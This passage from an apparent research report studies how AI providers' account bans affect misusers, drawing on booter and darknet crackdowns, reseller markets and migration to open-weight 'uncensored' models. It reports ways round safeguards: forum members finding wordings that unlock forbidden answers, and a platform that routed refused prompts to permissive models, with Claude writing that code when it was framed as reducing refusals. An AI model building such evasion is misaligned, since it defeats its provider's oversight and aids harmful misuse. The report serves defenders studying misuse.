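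Providers could also buy from the sellers, as the researchers did. An investigator could send a request containing an unusual phrase through a reseller, then search the provider's records for that phrase to find the account the reseller used. Repeating this many times would reveal part of the reseller's pool of accounts. Banning only the accounts found this way would probably fail, as cancelling tokens did on Facebook, because the reseller would replace them faster than the investigator could find them. The sample would be more useful for learning what the accounts have in common.

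### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

A hacker in one of Anthropic's 2026 cases used a stolen API key for about three weeks. The provider can cancel a stolen key as soon as it notices the theft, but the thief can switch to another, and there is no payment card to trace.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had allegedly collected customers' keys from public sources to get into Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built the software and others adapted it and sold access. The buyers used it to make harmful images, including fake sexual pictures of celebrities, which took very little skill compared with building the tools.

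A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the operation. In February 2025, the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. By then, people in the group's chat channels were guessing who else the company had identified, and some had published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame one another.

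This is some evidence of fear, which an ordinary account ban rarely causes. A named defendant may lose a job, a bank account or the freedom to travel, whereas a banned reseller loses a few dollars' worth of accounts. The quarrels could also have damaged the trust the group needed to do business. However, Microsoft's announcement gave no figures for the use of stolen keys before and after the seizure, so we can't tell whether total theft fell or other groups took over the customers.

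Lawsuits are also too slow and expensive for most low-skill misuse. Microsoft had only a few suppliers to pursue, and their software served many users. Suing a content farm would cost far more than the farm earns, and a Virginia court order may have little effect on an office in Hanoi. The threat of a lawsuit is probably most useful against large resellers and toolmakers, especially those with property or customers in a country where the provider can enforce a judgment.

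### The missing experiment

No AI provider appears to have published a controlled test like Instagram's. One likely reason is that a control group requires the company to leave some known offenders alone. Instagram tolerated extra likes for a few weeks, but an AI company could be knowingly helping a romance scam find more victims, which would be hard to justify to those victims or to a court.

The company could compare two kinds of enforcement, so that no suspected network continues undisturbed. It might ban half of the networks immediately and ask the other half for identification before restoring their access. For less harmful misuse, such as search spam, it could also compare immediate bans with bans a week later.

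Measuring the result would be harder for an AI provider than it was for Instagram, which could see every like and follow that the services delivered. The provider would see an operator again only if the operator returned and left a recognisable trace, so the provider would need help from other AI companies, social networks and banks.

Companies may also fear that publishing the results would teach offenders which measures to evade. Instagram accepted some of that risk, but the published study left out enough detail to make its detection methods hard to copy. An AI company could likewise report how many networks returned within 30 days without explaining how it recognised them.

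The design would also have to account for resellers. If a provider picked individual accounts to ban at random, a reseller could move its customers from the banned accounts to the untouched ones, making the ban look less effective than it was. Assigning all of a reseller's accounts to the same kind of enforcement would work better. But with only a few dozen large resellers, one as rich as Alibaba could change the result.

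## Where offenders went after earlier crackdowns

AI providers publish little about what banned customers do next, but criminologists have studied displacement for more than thirty years. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police, lists five forms of displacement, in which offenders change the place, time, target, method or type of offence. When new offenders take over from people in prison, it counts as replacement instead. A scam office that buys new accounts after a ban is an example of displacement. If the office closes and a rival takes over its trade, the victims lose just as much, but the change is classed as replacement.

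A crackdown can also reduce crime that it didn't target, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders may overestimate how far the new measure reaches, or decide that the remaining opportunities aren't worth the effort. For example, a spammer who loses an OpenAI account might assume that Anthropic watches its customers just as closely.

### What 102 evaluations found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes offences harder or less rewarding without trying to reform the offender. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 looked for displacement or diffusion of benefits, and many tested for several forms. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was consistent with either effect, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix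 A*. The table combines the frequencies in the Center's *The Evidence on Displacement* with possible equivalents in AI misuse.

| What offenders might change | Tests | Found displacement | Found diffusion | Possible equivalent in AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% | Another provider or reseller |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% | Fake reviews instead of romance scams |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% | Victims in another country |
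| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% | An open-weight model or human translators |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% | A pause until a wave of bans has passed |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% | |

These are percentages of tests, so they don't mean that a quarter of the crime moved. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare how much crime moved with how much the measures prevented, and on average less crime moved than was prevented.

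The figure for diffusion depends heavily on geography, since 100 of the 152 findings of diffusion were in nearby areas. When tests for effects in other places are excluded, displacement appeared in 28% of cases and diffusion in only 17%. Physical distance doesn't affect how easily a banned customer can sign up with another AI provider, so the lower figure for diffusion is probably the better guide for AI companies.

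Many of the original evaluations had weak designs, and the review left out targeted police operations. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covered those separately and found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. Neither review could count offenders who moved to crimes that rarely appear in police records, so a burglar who took up internet fraud would have looked like one who had stopped offending.

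The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also cites a case from Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other crimes. Those procedures resemble an AI company's identity check, but a customer who fails a check at one AI company can try another the same day.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, people who offend for money, or as a career, are the most likely to look for a substitute when a crackdown blocks them. But after a crackdown on street prostitution in London, many of the women quit, having taken it up only because it was easy money. Someone who resells followers from a phone in the evenings might likewise stop after losing an AI account, but a scam office with rent and wages to pay probably wouldn't.

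### Raids on services that sell attacks

The closest online parallel is the trade in "booter" services, which flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Customers pay $10 to $20 a month and need almost no technical skill, because the service carries out the attack for them. Small booters often resell the capacity of larger ones, much as small AI resellers depend on bigger suppliers.

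In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how police action affected the number of attacks. They used records from decoy servers that attackers tried to exploit and the running totals that booters display on their websites. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the decoy data for June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and the time of year, and looked for periods when the actual number fell well below the estimate.

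*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to two later waves of raids. The researchers worked with the police, who redirected the seized web addresses to a page the researchers ran, so they could also see who was still trying to visit. The last column of the table multiplies the fall in attacks by its duration to give the number of weeks' worth of normal attacks each action prevented, if customers didn't postpone them.

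| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize the addresses of 48 booters, December 2022 | 20% to 40% | At most about 6 weeks | 1.2 to 2.4 |
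| Police seize the addresses of 11 booters, May 2023 | No significant fall | None | None |

Collier and colleagues first identified drops in attacks and then looked for events that matched them, which makes coincidental matches more likely. The forum also closed its booter section only weeks after the arrest of two men accused of running a leading service, so the arrests may have caused part of the effect attributed to the closure. Differences between countries make the link between crackdowns and these drops more believable. Attacks on French targets hardly changed after the FBI's operation, perhaps because France has its own French-language booters. When British police bought Google advertisements warning young people that such attacks were illegal, attacks on Britain stopped growing, while those on the United States continued to rise.

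*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the December 2018 operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon returned at a new address.

Before that operation, three large booters dominated the market. The FBI closed two, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Some customers tried smaller booters, but the extra demand could stop these services from working properly, so displacement was incomplete for a while.

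By spring 2019, the decoys were recording little growth, while the booters' own totals kept rising. Collier and colleagues believe the booters were switching to networks of hijacked computers, which the decoys couldn't detect. Someone with only the decoy data would have mistaken a change of method for a lasting fall in attacks. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it relied on its own records after a ban.

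### Closed websites, recovered attacks

The December 2022 raid hit half the booters operating at the time. Of the 48 that lost their addresses, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back after a median of 19 hours, mostly under nearly identical names, but with 80% to 90% fewer visits.

The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, even though those figures suggest the trade was badly damaged. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to small new services. The two biggest booters, which had escaped the raid, did not grow unusually afterwards. The police may not have caused all of the fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

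The raid drove some people out of the business. One operator advertised a booter's source code for sale, and another looked for freelance programming work. But customers still wanted the service, and other sellers provided it. Similarly, if an AI provider bans a spam network and it never returns, that is only weak evidence that there is less spam, since the people who ordered it may have found another supplier.

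### Darknet markets recovered within days

Buyers and sellers on darknet markets moved much faster. These markets are hidden websites where people trade drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods, mostly for Bitcoin. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, analysed 133 million Bitcoin transactions around 24 closures. Police had raided some of the markets, and the administrators of others had disappeared with their customers' money. After a closure, total trade returned to its earlier level in nine days on average, with a median of three.

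Five days after a market closed, the number of regular users active on another market was 85% of what the researchers would have expected without the closure. On average, two thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, usually one of the largest or one that already shared many users with the old one.

The people who moved had also traded more, with a median of roughly $3,900 compared with $390 for those who didn't. If half of a market's users quit, and each had traded a tenth as much as those who moved, only 9% of the trade would disappear. A provider that counted how many banned customers failed to return could overestimate its success in the same way. But the researchers identified users by grouping Bitcoin addresses, so they may have counted some people more than once. Also, 38% of the users made only one transaction, and some of them might never have come back even if their market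 had stayed open.

### How hard it is to find a substitute

The forum's closure of its booter section had the longest-lasting effect in Collier and colleagues' study, although it shut down no booters. It removed the place where customers found and compared them. After the 2022 raid, an important directory of booters also closed. About three quarters of the network addresses that connected to the seized websites connected to only one of them, which suggests that many customers didn't know where else to look.

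This obstacle hardly exists for commercial AI models, whose makers advertise them everywhere. It matters more for resellers, because a customer in a country that a provider doesn't serve has to find one. Marketplaces or search engines might therefore hurt resellers more by removing their advertisements than a provider would by banning their accounts. The forum evidence supports this idea but doesn't show how quickly AI resellers would find new places to advertise.

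### How much skill the move requires

Small technical obstacles stopped many booter customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of one large service's PayPal customers switched to paying it in Bitcoin, according to an earlier study cited by Collier and colleagues, though some of the others may have gone to a competitor. Vu and colleagues found that only about 2% of visits to seized websites came through public proxies, which would have hidden the visitors' IP addresses from the police. Most customers seem to have had little technical knowledge or little fear of being caught.

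Switching chatbots is easier than learning to use Bitcoin, which booter customers each had to manage themselves. The staff of a scam office can copy their usual request into a different window. Switching to an open-weight model takes more work, because someone has to choose it, install it and provide a powerful enough computer. But only one person in the office needs to know how, and a clerk who translates greetings might not even notice the change.

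### Whether customers trust the new supplier

In July 2017, the FBI closed AlphaBay, then a leading darknet market. Many of its users fled to Hansa, a competitor that Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days before closing it and announcing the operation. *Lost in the Dream* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) studied 220 sellers who joined another market, Dream Market, that summer. It traced 131 of them to AlphaBay, Hansa or both, but only 2% of the 220 came from Hansa alone.

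Hansa was far smaller than AlphaBay, so we would expect fewer sellers from it anyway. The researchers could find no record for the other 89 sellers. Some were probably newcomers. Others may have given up their old names, and the good reviews attached to those names, because they feared the police could identify them. If so, the operation set those sellers back even though it didn't stop them.

Sellers can also keep the trust they have built when they move to a new market. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* describes how sellers from the market Archetyp reappeared on forums within hours of its closure in June 2025 and used cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* found that after an earlier market closed, sellers rejected its official successor and followed respected colleagues to Archetyp.

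Users of commercial AI models can test a new model with one message, and the company behind it has a public reputation, so they don't need this kind of reassurance. Resellers are riskier because they can read their customers' scripts, substitute a worse model or vanish with a prepaid balance. British police set up fake booters to make customers suspicious of the real ones, and a fake AI reseller might have a similar effect. But it would also attract the students and programmers who use resellers for ordinary work.

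### What repeated enforcement achieves

The second wave of booter raids came less than five months after the first. Nine of its 11 targets had already lost an address in the first wave, in December, and all 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. Those nine took a median of one hour to get a newly registered address working, compared with eight hours for the services that came back after the first wave. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first raid may have removed the least committed operators, leaving those who were prepared to start again.

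Repeated action against counterfeit-software sellers worked better when it took away their bank accounts, which are much harder to replace than web addresses. An AI account costs about as little as a web address if the provider requires only a phone number, so repeated bans will probably lead resellers to keep spare accounts. Bans should have more effect if each new account also requires a different person with a valid passport.

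AI providers can ban accounts every day, whereas the police needed months and the help of several countries to prepare each wave. This advantage may let a provider keep an operation in the disrupted state that followed the first raid, provided it recognises the operation's new accounts quickly enough.

### Why a ban is weaker than a raid

A raid takes a supplier away from all its customers, but a customer banned by one AI company can still use that company's competitors, which are legal businesses that operate openly. The falls of 20% to 40% after the booter raids are therefore probably too optimistic as a forecast of what one AI company's bans would achieve, unless other companies act against the same customers.

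Closing a large AI reseller would resemble a police raid on a booter, a service that sells denial-of-service attacks. When police took down the booter Webstresser, several smaller ones disappeared too, apparently because they had been reselling its attacks. Customers may also be slow to notice such a closure. One customer's software was still requesting attacks from a booter months after it was seized in 2022.

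Nobody can shut down an open-weight model this way, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it. The booter trade posed a similar problem, since the source code of many booters had leaked. Raids still reduced attacks for a time because someone had to run each service, advertise it and collect the money. In slides about their research, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who manage the servers, whose work takes some technical skill but is tedious and brings them little respect.

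Someone who sells access to an open-weight model has the same weaknesses. The service needs a server, a way to take payments and an address customers can find, and police or hosting companies can act against each of these. A scam office that runs the model only for its own staff doesn't need to advertise it or take payments. It still depends on whoever maintains the computer, but outsiders may never learn that the computer exists.

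## Evidence that misusers move to open-weight models

If a banned scam office opens new accounts with the same provider, investigators have some chance of recognising it. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computer instead, its activity no longer appears in any AI company's records. Most evidence of switching to open-weight models therefore comes from what offenders tell each other and from traces on the websites they publish.

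### What members of underground forums use AI for

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied forums where people trade tools and advice for cybercrime. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "LLM", and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025.

The researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads by hand. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 across topics, then added 2,603 that a language model had identified as discussing AI-assisted programming and hacking. About four in five of the model's threads were relevant, but on their own they would have made programming look like the main use of AI. The other two samples included uses that were far more common.

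Those uses were mostly search spam, social media bots and romance fraud, which earn little per page or message and relied on automation long before ChatGPT. One member suggested copying a public directory of local doctors and having a model turn each entry into sentences to fill hundreds of pages. Another wrote a paragraph and asked ChatGPT to expand it, hoping that Google wouldn't penalise the result. In romance fraud, some members used AI to talk to more people at once, and others used it to make better material for a few. All of this still took a lot of manual work, and only a fraction of those who tried it earned a steady income.

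### How members react to refusals and bans

Until late 2024, members could often find a wording that made a commercial model answer a forbidden request. After that, new wordings became hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some members began sharing old wordings for use on open-weight models, where they keep working because nobody updates a downloaded copy. But these models were generally much worse than commercial ones, ran more slowly and needed a lot of computing power. Many members also said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused less often than American ones. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards cause novices real difficulty, even though experts can get around them.

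Forum members reacted to bans mainly by looking for new accounts. They traded accounts for the main chatbots and asked for help evading bans, as earlier forum members had done with social media accounts. Many also reached their usage limits quickly and wanted cheap premium subscriptions. They would have been unlikely to go to this trouble if they had thought a local model was just as good.

In one exchange, a member described seeing others use a local model for romance scams. They gave it a false profile with photos and videos, then let it answer messages by itself. The member added that a complicated question would expose the model. The account is second-hand and dates from spring 2025, and newer open-weight models would probably answer such questions better.

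Some people have tried to sell access to chatbots without safeguards. Sellers promised that WormGPT and similar products would answer anything, but forum members speculated about them more than they used them, and interest fell after early 2024. Self-described developers of one of these products said that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a free open-weight model, and that anyone could get results at least as good by manipulating ChatGPT.

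The researchers also counted how many threads mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other commercial products over time. They didn't do the same for Llama, Qwen or other open-weight families, so their figures can't show whether interest in those models grew. Anyone could join the forums, so an operator with a profitable method had good reason not to share it there. A company like BeeUp in Hanoi may never have used the forums.

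### Thousands of models without safeguards

Many open-weight models that rarely refuse requests are available to download. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for such models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. The site had too many models to test individually, so they recorded which models and training data each one came from. Starting with 1,218 models that they knew had no safeguards, they examined 17,104 models and classified 11,598 of them as "uncensored".

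They then tested a random sample of 84 models, and all lacked safeguards. With a sample of that size, the error rate could still be about 3.5%, or roughly 400 wrongly classified models.

The "uncensored" category also includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded one (more than 19 million times) was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary model that the French company Mistral released without safeguards. Researchers and businesses use it as a starting point for their own models.

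*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study from Drexel University, instead searched Hugging Face for words that developers use to advertise that they have removed a model's safeguards. It found 8,608 repositories, pages that usually hold one model each. The two counts probably overlap a great deal, so adding them would overstate the total.

The Drexel researchers also tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or instructions for crimes. These models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Larger models weren't consistently more compliant, and some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

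This difference matters much less to a scam office than to someone writing malware. Suppose the office sends 1,000 requests, and only ten openly ask for something unsafe. If both models answer all the ordinary requests, the unmodified model would answer about 992 in total and the modified one 998. For a malware developer whose 1,000 requests were all openly harmful, the unmodified model would answer 192 and the modified one 800.

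### Why downloads don't measure misuse

Hugging Face's download counts don't measure how many people use a model or show what they use it for. A company that starts a fresh rented server every morning may download the same model 365 times a year, while a scam office with sixty employees can download it once and share it.

Some repositories hide their download counts. The counts that others publish understate use because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* therefore treats downloads as a measure of how widely people distribute a model.

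Twenty publishers account for nearly 86% of the downloads. If Hugging Face removed their models, newcomers would have more difficulty finding one. But people who already had copies could keep using and sharing them, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had already spread to five other platforms.

Lin's team also searched for services built on these models. Through seven public directories of AI tools, they found 52 web applications offering erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and help with hacking, among other things. They found another 32 listings on underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Spam and romance scams weren't among the main uses in either place. But a scam office has no reason to advertise the translation tool its own staff use, so this kind of search would probably miss it.

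### A fake-news network with its own models

The clearest case of self-hosting is CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516. NewsGuard counts its fake local newspapers among AI content farms. CopyCop was already using generative AI in June 2024, when the security company Recorded Future (2024) found more than 1,000 invented journalists on 120 new websites.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that two versions of Meta's Llama 3 without safeguards probably wrote the articles on more than 300 further CopyCop websites. The network ran these models itself "rather than relying on Western AI service providers".

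This suggests that CopyCop left a commercial provider, but doesn't prove it. Its self-hosting was "newly observed" in 2025 but could have begun earlier, and it is uncertain which models it used before. Its motive also has to be inferred. Running its own models protects the network from bans, but it also keeps its prompts away from American companies, which would appeal to a network supported by Russian military intelligence even if no provider had ever banned it.

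Both versions of Llama had 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025. A model of this size takes 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, or about 4 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped fund the network's AI servers, but a content farm could run a model of this size without government funding.

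A small model was apparently good enough because most of the articles were filler. Of 35 websites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten news from other outlets. These articles only had to make the websites look real until the network needed them. The network's most damaging material, such as deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers, probably came from people at a Moscow organisation that worked with it.

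CopyCop also began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. This shows that a self-hosting operation can expand into new languages, though not how natural its articles seem to native speakers. Clumsy writing may matter more in a romance scam, where it could make a victim suspicious after weeks of work by the scammer, than in a fake newspaper, which might only lose a reader.

### Where other operators went

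Anthropic's 2026 case reports describe several operators who found a way to continue after refusals, bans or limits. Most kept using commercial models.

| Operator | Obstacle | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A platform that resold AI access to biologists | Claude refused some of its customers' requests | Sent such requests to more permissive models |
| The same platform | Anthropic banned its accounts | Returned to Claude under new identities |
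| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company | Safeguards made Claude's answers worse | Switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model |
| A social media marketer in Kenya | OpenAI had identified repeat offending on its own service | Used Claude |
| A fake-news producer in Bangladesh | Usage limits and the risk of detection | Rotated among 29 Claude accounts |

The biology platform is the best example of rerouting prompts to more permissive models. Its developers wrote a test to run before each update, which failed if a prompt Claude normally refused still reached Claude. They got Claude to write much of the code by presenting it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Anthropic doesn't identify these models, except to say that one belonged to a competitor, so the case doesn't establish a move to open-weight models.

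The same platform switched models when its requests were refused and switched accounts when it was banned. A scam office rarely needs to switch models, because almost any model will translate its greetings. Virologists switching models is therefore weak evidence about what a romance scammer would do after a ban.

Some people accept a weaker commercial model before they look elsewhere. The bird flu researcher in another of Anthropic's cases couldn't get the company's stronger models to help with dangerous experiments, so they spent weeks using one of its weakest models and moved to another after Anthropic retired it.

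Others use commercial and local models together. A Chinese military researcher connected a self-hosted model to targeting software that Claude had helped build, and the consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system that ran on local models. Both cases required engineering skills, but a scam business could divide its work the same way. It could pay a programmer for a few weeks to build chat software with Claude, then have its staff use the software with an open-weight model. Banning the programmer's account afterwards wouldn't stop the staff from using the software.

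### Two fake-news businesses that stayed with Claude

The Bangladeshi operation was closer to an ordinary content farm. One person used a program to request invented political news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The program requested at least 1,500 headlines in 100 batches, only three or four batches per account. A slow local computer could have handled that much work. The operator may have preferred Claude's Bengali, or may have found new accounts easier to manage than a local model.

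Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for why LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude instead of an open-weight model. Anthropic linked the agency to about 70 fake news websites. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and changed its political position to suit whoever was paying. It had built software that requested articles in a fixed format and published them automatically, so it could probably have installed an open-weight model.

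LKM and CopyCop made similar products, yet only CopyCop is known to have run its own models. One difference is that LKM was in France, where it could buy access to Claude openly. CopyCop's operators worked with organisations in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't allow use of its models. They would have needed false accounts or a reseller from the beginning, so self-hosting saved them more trouble than it would have saved LKM.

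### The operators that AI companies can't see

Most known cases of operators staying with commercial models come from AI companies' own records, which exclude anyone who left. If a provider bans 100 scam offices and 40 return, it can describe those 40 in detail, but it can't tell how many of the other 60 closed and how many moved to an open-weight model such as Llama. OpenAI's report on Chinese influence operators has the same problem. These operators kept using OpenAI's models even though an official strategy favoured local ones, but any colleagues who followed the strategy wouldn't have appeared in OpenAI's records.

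Outsiders can detect self-hosting only if the operator is careless or needs to reach the model over the internet. Recorded Future found that a website associated with John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs CopyCop's sites, displayed a login page in March 2025 for software often used with self-hosted models. A scam office whose staff used a model only over a local network would leave no such trace.

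There still appears to be no well-documented case of a scam office or commercial content farm that switched to its own model after a ban. Content farms are the best place to look for one because they publish what they write. If a provider banned 25 accounts at a company like BeeUp and told researchers the date, they could compare the company's posts before and after. A lasting fall in output would suggest that the ban had hurt the business. If the number of posts stayed the same but their style changed abruptly, the company had probably found another model. The researchers would need further evidence to tell whether the new model was open-weight.

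### What keeps businesses on commercial models

Better quality alone is unlikely to keep a spam business using commercial models instead of open-weight ones. CopyCop filled hundreds of websites with the help of small models, and open-weight models have improved since. The main exception may be languages with little training text, in which small models tend to be weaker. For example, a weak model would do more harm to a scam that depends on long conversations in Haitian Creole than to a website that rewrites English news.

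Speed is a bigger obstacle for a large office, because a laptop that works well for one person may be far too slow for the whole office. Hughes and colleagues used an open-weight model on a local machine to classify their 97,895 forum threads, which took four days, or about 3.5 seconds per thread. Sixty employees who each send one request a minute would together send one every second, more than three times as fast as that machine processed threads. The fake dating apps sent almost two messages a second. The comparison is rough because forum threads are often longer than chat messages and better hardware would be faster.

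Misusers can also get cheap access to commercial models through discounted resellers and stolen API keys. A business that does this saves little by buying a computer to run an open-weight model, even if the model itself is free.

The "Date Bait" romance scammers had to ask ChatGPT how to connect their software to an API, so they would probably have struggled to maintain a server. But help is easy to find. Lin and colleagues found that experienced forum members gave beginners detailed instructions and ready-made scripts for building their own substitutes for WormGPT. A commercial chatbot could also explain how to install an ordinary open-weight model, since thousands of honest customers ask the same thing.

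Old open-weight models are not updated, which makes them unattractive to programmers but could be an advantage for a scam office. Its staff use the same scripts for months, and a model that never changes will keep handling them the same way. A commercial provider can replace its model with a version that writes differently or refuses more.

Convenience is probably the main reason operators stay with commercial models as long as accounts are easy to replace. An office that can buy new accounts in an afternoon has little reason to learn to use other models. It might well switch if it lost its accounts every week and each new one required another person with a passport. Most known operators stayed with commercial models while accounts were easy to replace, which doesn't mean they would stay if accounts became harder to replace.

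### Bans by companies that host open-weight models

An office that wants to leave OpenAI or Anthropic can pay for a hosted open-weight service instead of buying a powerful computer. The service can look for the same signals as any other provider and ban the customer. Some developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Mistral, run such services themselves.

Hosts rarely offer models without safeguards. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one such model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that offers models from many companies. Someone who wants a modified model therefore usually has to run it on their own computer or a rented server. This does little to stop a scam office, which seldom needs a modified model.

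A ban by one host may also be easier to evade than a ban by Anthropic. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners can legitimately sell access to Claude, but many competing hosts may offer the same version of Llama. A banned customer can move to another host and keep using the same model and prompts, losing even less quality than they would by switching from Claude to ChatGPT.

Services like OpenRouter could make such bans more effective, because closing one account there removes a customer's access to models run by many different companies. But if those companies see only the service's shared account, they face the same difficulty as a provider whose customers come through a reseller.

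A rented server gives investigators less information. The company that owns it knows who pays and how much computing power they use, but doesn't normally read what a model on the server writes. It can close the account if the police or another company complains, but someone first has to connect the scam to the server, which is difficult if the scam's staff copy each message into WhatsApp by hand.

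Little is publicly known about how often hosts look for scams or ban customers. A small host may have no investigators, and it loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away. Warnings from larger companies could partly make up for these weaknesses. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer because OpenAI had told it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Anthropic discovered that the marketer was ordering political posts in batches of exactly 50, then banned the account. OpenAI could send a similar warning to a company that hosts Llama, but it would help only if that company had someone to investigate.

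## A cost model of when bans deter and when they displace

A spammer or scammer who loses an AI account can buy another, move to an open-weight model or give up. For one who cares only about money, the choice depends on what each option costs per message. The calculation below compares those costs. It is an original, untested illustration, and several of its inputs are assumptions.

With a commercial model, each message costs

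a/n + p

where a is the cost of a working account, n is the number of messages it sends before the provider bans it, and p is the provider's price for one message. With an open-weight model, each message costs

q + F/N + d

where q is the price of running the model for one message, F is the one-off cost of setting it up, N is the number of messages the operator will send with it, and d is the income lost per message because the new model does the job less well. A message means one request and its answer, so an article counts as one message.

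The operator earns v per message after wages and other expenses, takes the cheaper route, and stops only if both routes cost more than v. A provider can raise a/n as high as it likes, but the operator can avoid that cost by switching to the open-weight route. If that route is still profitable, bans alone won't make the operator stop.

### What a ban adds to the cost of a message

The average American price of a phone verification is 26 cents. If an account lasts 1,000 messages, verification adds 0.026 cents to the cost of each message. To add one cent per message, the provider would have to ban the account after 26 messages or raise the cost of an account to $10.

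The campaigns to copy Claude give a rough idea of n. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in February 2026, or about 670 per false account, so the cost of an account would add 0.04 cents to each exchange. Moonshot's relay sent only about 56 exchanges per account, which would add nearly half a cent to each. Some of these accounts may have sent more outside the period Anthropic counted, and a scam office may use its accounts differently.

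Content filters are unlikely to shorten the life of a romance scammer's account. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 250 artificial romance-scam conversations, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. At 40 turns a day, the filters checked about 70,000 messages without correctly identifying one conversation as a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but for the wrong reasons, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. A provider would have to find these accounts through payments, timing and repeated scripts.

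Identity checks can add much more to the cost. The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them survivors of trafficking, and found that scammers paid $70 to $100 for each identity they used to set up social media and dating profiles. If an AI account needed one of these identities and lasted 1,000 messages, the identity would add 7 to 10 cents per message.

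### What the models cost

OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a small commercial model. At those prices, generating an article of about 750 words (1,000 tokens) from 1,000 tokens of instructions costs 0.06 cents.

DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists the company's hosted price for the open-weight model as 30 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, or 0.15 cents per article. A slightly older DeepSeek model is cheaper than Luna. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists it at 9 cents for input and 18 cents for output, or 0.027 cents per article.

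Competition partly explains why the prices are so close. OpenAI cut the price of Luna's predecessor by about 80% in July 2026 after making its systems more efficient, and according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), cheap Chinese open-weight models had pressured American companies to justify their prices. Some commercial models cost more, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison listed at $1 and $5 that month and which would cost 0.6 cents per article.

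A spammer could also run the model on their own computer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is free to download under a permissive licence (Doets, 2026, *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*). But it has 552 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop, so someone without a powerful computer would have to use a smaller model.

### A spam site and a romance scam

Suppose a spam site publishes 100,000 articles, each gets ten views, and the site earns $2 per thousand views. That is two cents per article, and the site has almost no expenses. Moving to a hosted open-weight model means paying a programmer $500, and the new articles attract 5% fewer readers.

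The romance scam sends a million requests. Each contains 2,000 tokens of chat history and instructions and produces a 100-token reply. A full conversation lasts 60 days at 40 requests a day, or 2,400 requests. One conversation in 20 ends with a payment of $20,000, so the scam takes in about 42 cents per request. Victims often lose more than $20,000, according to Gressel's team, but many conversations end well before 60 days.

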